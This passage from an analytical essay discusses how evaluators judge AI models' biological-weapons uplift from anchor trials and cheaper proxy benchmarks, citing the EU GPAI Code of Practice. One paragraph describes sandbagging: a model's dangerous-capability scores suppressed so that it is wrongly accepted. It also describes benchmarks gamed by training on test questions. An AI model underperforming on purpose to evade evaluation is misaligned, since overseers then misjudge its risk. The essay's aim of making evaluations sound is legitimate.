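Evaluators can make some decisions without estimating the size of uplift from the proxy. They need an anchor study of one model and a judgment that that model's uplift is acceptable. If the proxy ranks models correctly, any model that scores no higher than the anchor model gives no more real uplift, so it is also acceptable under the same conditions. Evaluators can't tell from the proxy whether a higher-scoring model is acceptable, because it may help only slightly more than the anchor model or many times as much.

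In the example at the start of this section, suppose evaluators measure the second model's real ratio, find that it is 1.2, and accept the model. They can then accept the first model without a trial. They can't accept the third this way, which is the right result because its real ratio is 4. They don't need to know that a ratio of 3 on the proxy corresponds to a real ratio of 1.2.

By the same rule, if an anchor study shows that a model gives unacceptable uplift, every model at or above it does too. One commenter on SecureBio's post points out that evaluators then need to ask whether later models' safeguards hold. With one acceptable anchor and one unacceptable anchor, only the models between them are undetermined, and evaluators can narrow that range by testing the middle model each time. Seven undetermined models would take at most three more trials if each trial gave a clear result.

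Measurement error makes "at or below" stricter than it sounds. If two models' proxy scores each have a standard error of 3 points, the new model has to score about 7 points below the anchor before an evaluator can be 95% confident that its true score is lower. The anchor study's uplift estimate also has error, so someone deciding whether the anchor model is acceptable should look at the top of the confidence interval, not the central estimate.

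The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to comply with the EU's AI Act, already contains a version of this rule. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if the developer foresees no materially different route to harm, the new model scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks, and no known difference between the models would materially increase the risk. The developer must also allow a margin for measurement error. A developer whose model qualifies has lighter duties and, for example, does not have to give outside evaluators free access to the model for monitoring after release.

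The benchmark condition is stricter than a single ranking because one higher score is enough to fail it. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 would fail it when compared with Opus 4.5 because it scored higher on two sets of questions. The developer may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk, but deciding that an increase is minor again requires judging its size.

Becoming a reference model requires less than an anchor study. A model qualifies if it has been through the full risk assessment and the developer has found its risks acceptable. It can also qualify if it was on the market before the code appeared, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think it unsafe. In that case the ranking may be correct, but nobody has measured the reference model's uplift.

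The rule's main weakness is that it accepts few of the models that matter most. A new leading model usually scores above all earlier models, so the rule classes it as undetermined. The rule is more useful for the smaller, cheaper models that developers release alongside their best one, and for developers who are a generation behind.

### Calibration curves, margins and upper bounds

Evaluators who want to decide about models above the anchor have to assume more than order.

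| Method | What evaluators need | Main assumption | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order with one anchor | One model measured on the target | The proxy ranks the new model correctly against the anchor | Models at or below an acceptable anchor are acceptable |
| Calibration curve | Several models measured on the target | New models follow the same relationship | An estimate of real uplift, with an error |
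| Safety margin | A limit on how far the proxy can understate uplift | The limit holds for new models | Models below a reduced cut-off are acceptable |
| Upper bound | A proxy that everyone must be able to complete to reach the target | Nobody can go round it, and testers got the model's best performance | The largest possible uplift difference, but not the ratio |

A calibration curve is most reliable between the models that evaluators have measured. If they know that a proxy score of 1.5 corresponds to a real ratio of 1.05 and a score of 3 corresponds to 1.2, then a model that scores 2 must have a real ratio between 1.05 and 1.2, as long as higher proxy scores mean higher real ratios. Beyond those points, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line through the same two points predicts a real ratio of 1.5 for the model that scores 6, but its real ratio is 4.

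Calibration also requires results from many models. *PACE* (2026) predicts AI agents' performance on four expensive benchmarks from a selection of cheaper test questions. The researchers had results from 14 leading models, which they warn may be too few to weight individual questions reliably. They also don't know whether the method would work for agents with different tools. Laboratory trials need human participants, unlike these benchmarks, so they are likely to test far fewer than 14 models.

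A loose pass mark makes a calibration curve almost useless for thresholds. If a proxy barely meets the R² pass mark of 0.25 from Vaccaro and colleagues, its typical prediction error is only 13% smaller than the error from predicting the average every time.

To set a safety margin, evaluators need to know the worst error the proxy could make, but not the curve. Suppose the policy threshold is a ratio of 5 for a whole attack, and the proxy covers one of five independent steps. If AI might help equally with the other four, a ratio of 5^(1/5), or 1.38, on the proxy is enough to reach the threshold. With ten steps, a ratio of 1.17 is enough. Detecting a ratio that small requires thousands of participants, so evaluators may be unable to measure uplift precisely enough to apply a safe margin.

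Developers who sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* must apply a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to get the model's best performance, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that people bypass. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Past accuracy would be the best guide, but evaluators of weapons risk have no record of it.

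An upper bound requires no calibration, so evaluators should use one whenever they can find a proxy that is a necessary step. But once many people complete that step, the bound is too high to support any decision. If a model is above the anchor and there is no useful upper bound, the developer has little choice but to apply strong safeguards until someone runs another anchor study.

### When acceptance lapses

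A model judged acceptable can become unacceptable even if it doesn't change. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* therefore requires developers to state, before release, which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their reasons for accepting a risk. For a decision based on an anchor study, those conditions concern the users, the tools, the comparison group and the obstacles that AI doesn't affect.

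Users become more skilled with AI over time. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might gain little from AI in a trial but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. If the anchor study used beginners, its result becomes outdated as beginners become rarer. Evaluators could measure participants' experience with AI, report results separately for experienced users, and base acceptance on those results.

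A study of novices may also be a poor guide to uplift for people with scientific training. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that experts benefit from better models before novices do, because they know what to ask and can judge the answers, so a threshold based on novices would trigger too late. This is plausible but unproven, and until someone measures it, a judgment that the risk from novices is acceptable shouldn't be extended to experts.

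New tools have a similar effect. Goemans and colleagues point out that an attacker with technical skills could build an automated agent around a model, which might be more capable than the same attacker chatting with it. An anchor study in which people only chatted with the model doesn't cover this. Developers also change models after release, sometimes without announcing it. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues found that a public model began refusing many more requests while the team was still designing its experiment. That change probably reduced uplift, but an update could also increase it, so acceptance should apply to a particular version with particular tools.

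The control group is harder to keep constant. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI and 20% with a new model, a ratio of 4. A few years later, ordinary search engines and word processors contain AI, and 16% of the control group succeed. The ratio for the same model is now 1.25, although people who use it are as dangerous as before. This is a form of the "boiling frog" problem, in which a gradually rising baseline hides the total increase in risk.

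For its higher chemical and biological weapons threshold, Anthropic compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. CSIS instead recommends measuring how much risk the model adds beyond the tools an actor already has. Comparing the model with current tools is better for deciding whether withholding it would achieve anything, since an attacker could use another model. But this comparison hides a gradual rise in total risk, so evaluators should report both. Reproducing the internet of 2023 gets harder every year, however. Participants in the control group can use restricted laptops with AI sites blocked, and some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested an amnesty at the end of a study for participants who admit they used AI.

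Under the security rules in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, a developer doesn't have to protect a model from theft if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little. Qualifying for it doesn't mean that either model is safe, and the exemption covers more models each time someone releases a more capable one for download.

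Changes in the control group affect the ranking of models less, because the group's score cancels out when two models are compared against the same group. But if everyone's ordinary software contains AI, participants given a weak model can use that software to compensate, which makes differences between models harder to detect.

Uplift can also grow when a bottleneck eases. In the earlier example, only one person in ten could obtain a required material, which kept the uplift difference at about 0.5 percentage points. If half could obtain it, the difference would be 2.3 points with the same model and the same ratio. CSIS notes that the United States has not finished updating its rules for screening synthetic DNA orders. A developer that accepts a model's risk partly because such controls exist should reconsider if they weaken.

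Developers can plan some of these checks in advance. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text of the EU code, describes lighter tests at set trigger points, such as a date, an amount of computing power or a change in who has access. A worrying result leads to a deeper assessment, in which the developer can reuse earlier work that is still valid. Goemans and colleagues would add written procedures for revising the safety case when circumstances change and for taking the model offline quickly.

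### Keeping anchor studies current

New models appear much faster than anyone can run laboratory trials, so most evaluations will have to rely on cheap tests, with occasional trials to check them against. SecureBio's "correlates of uplift" are an attempt to connect the two. Researchers would record how participants used the models during a trial and identify where the advice helped or misled them. They would then look for benchmark questions that test the same points. If one model's advice had helped people avoid a common mistake and another's had not, the first model should score higher on a good benchmark. A later model's answers to those questions would give some idea of how it would have done in the trial.

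This is more informative than correlating total scores because it can show why people failed. It still requires assuming that better advice would have changed the result.

Developers can also game known benchmarks. *PACE* warns that a developer could raise its scores by training on the selected questions. On dangerous-capability tests, the incentive is to score low, and SecureBio warns that a company could suppress its model's performance while the underlying ability continued to grow. Such a model would rank below the anchor and be wrongly accepted. Evaluators can make this harder by keeping questions private and replacing them regularly.

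SecureBio thinks researchers might be able to repeat a large uplift study once a year. A researcher who helped run the 2025 laboratory trial has proposed about two a year, and more later, to check the benchmarks that developers run on each release between trials. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million. The same researcher puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million, so a trial isn't always more expensive than a benchmark, although a benchmark is much cheaper to run again. The greater obstacle is finding people who can organise a trial. The 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was under way.

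Most of the costs are fixed, so testing several models in one trial costs less than running a trial for each. Evaluators should therefore include several models and give each its own group of participants, which the 2025 trial did not do. Separate groups would provide several anchors at once and directly check the proxy's ranking, though each group would have to be large enough to give a usable result.

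Twice-yearly trials make sense only for releases that a developer can reverse. If a developer keeps control of a model and a later trial shows more uplift than expected, the developer can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. It should build those safeguards before the trial results arrive, because they take months to develop. A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, and a release is also effectively irreversible if the harm possible before the next trial is too great to accept. In either case, a model that ranks above every acceptable anchor needs its own trial before release.
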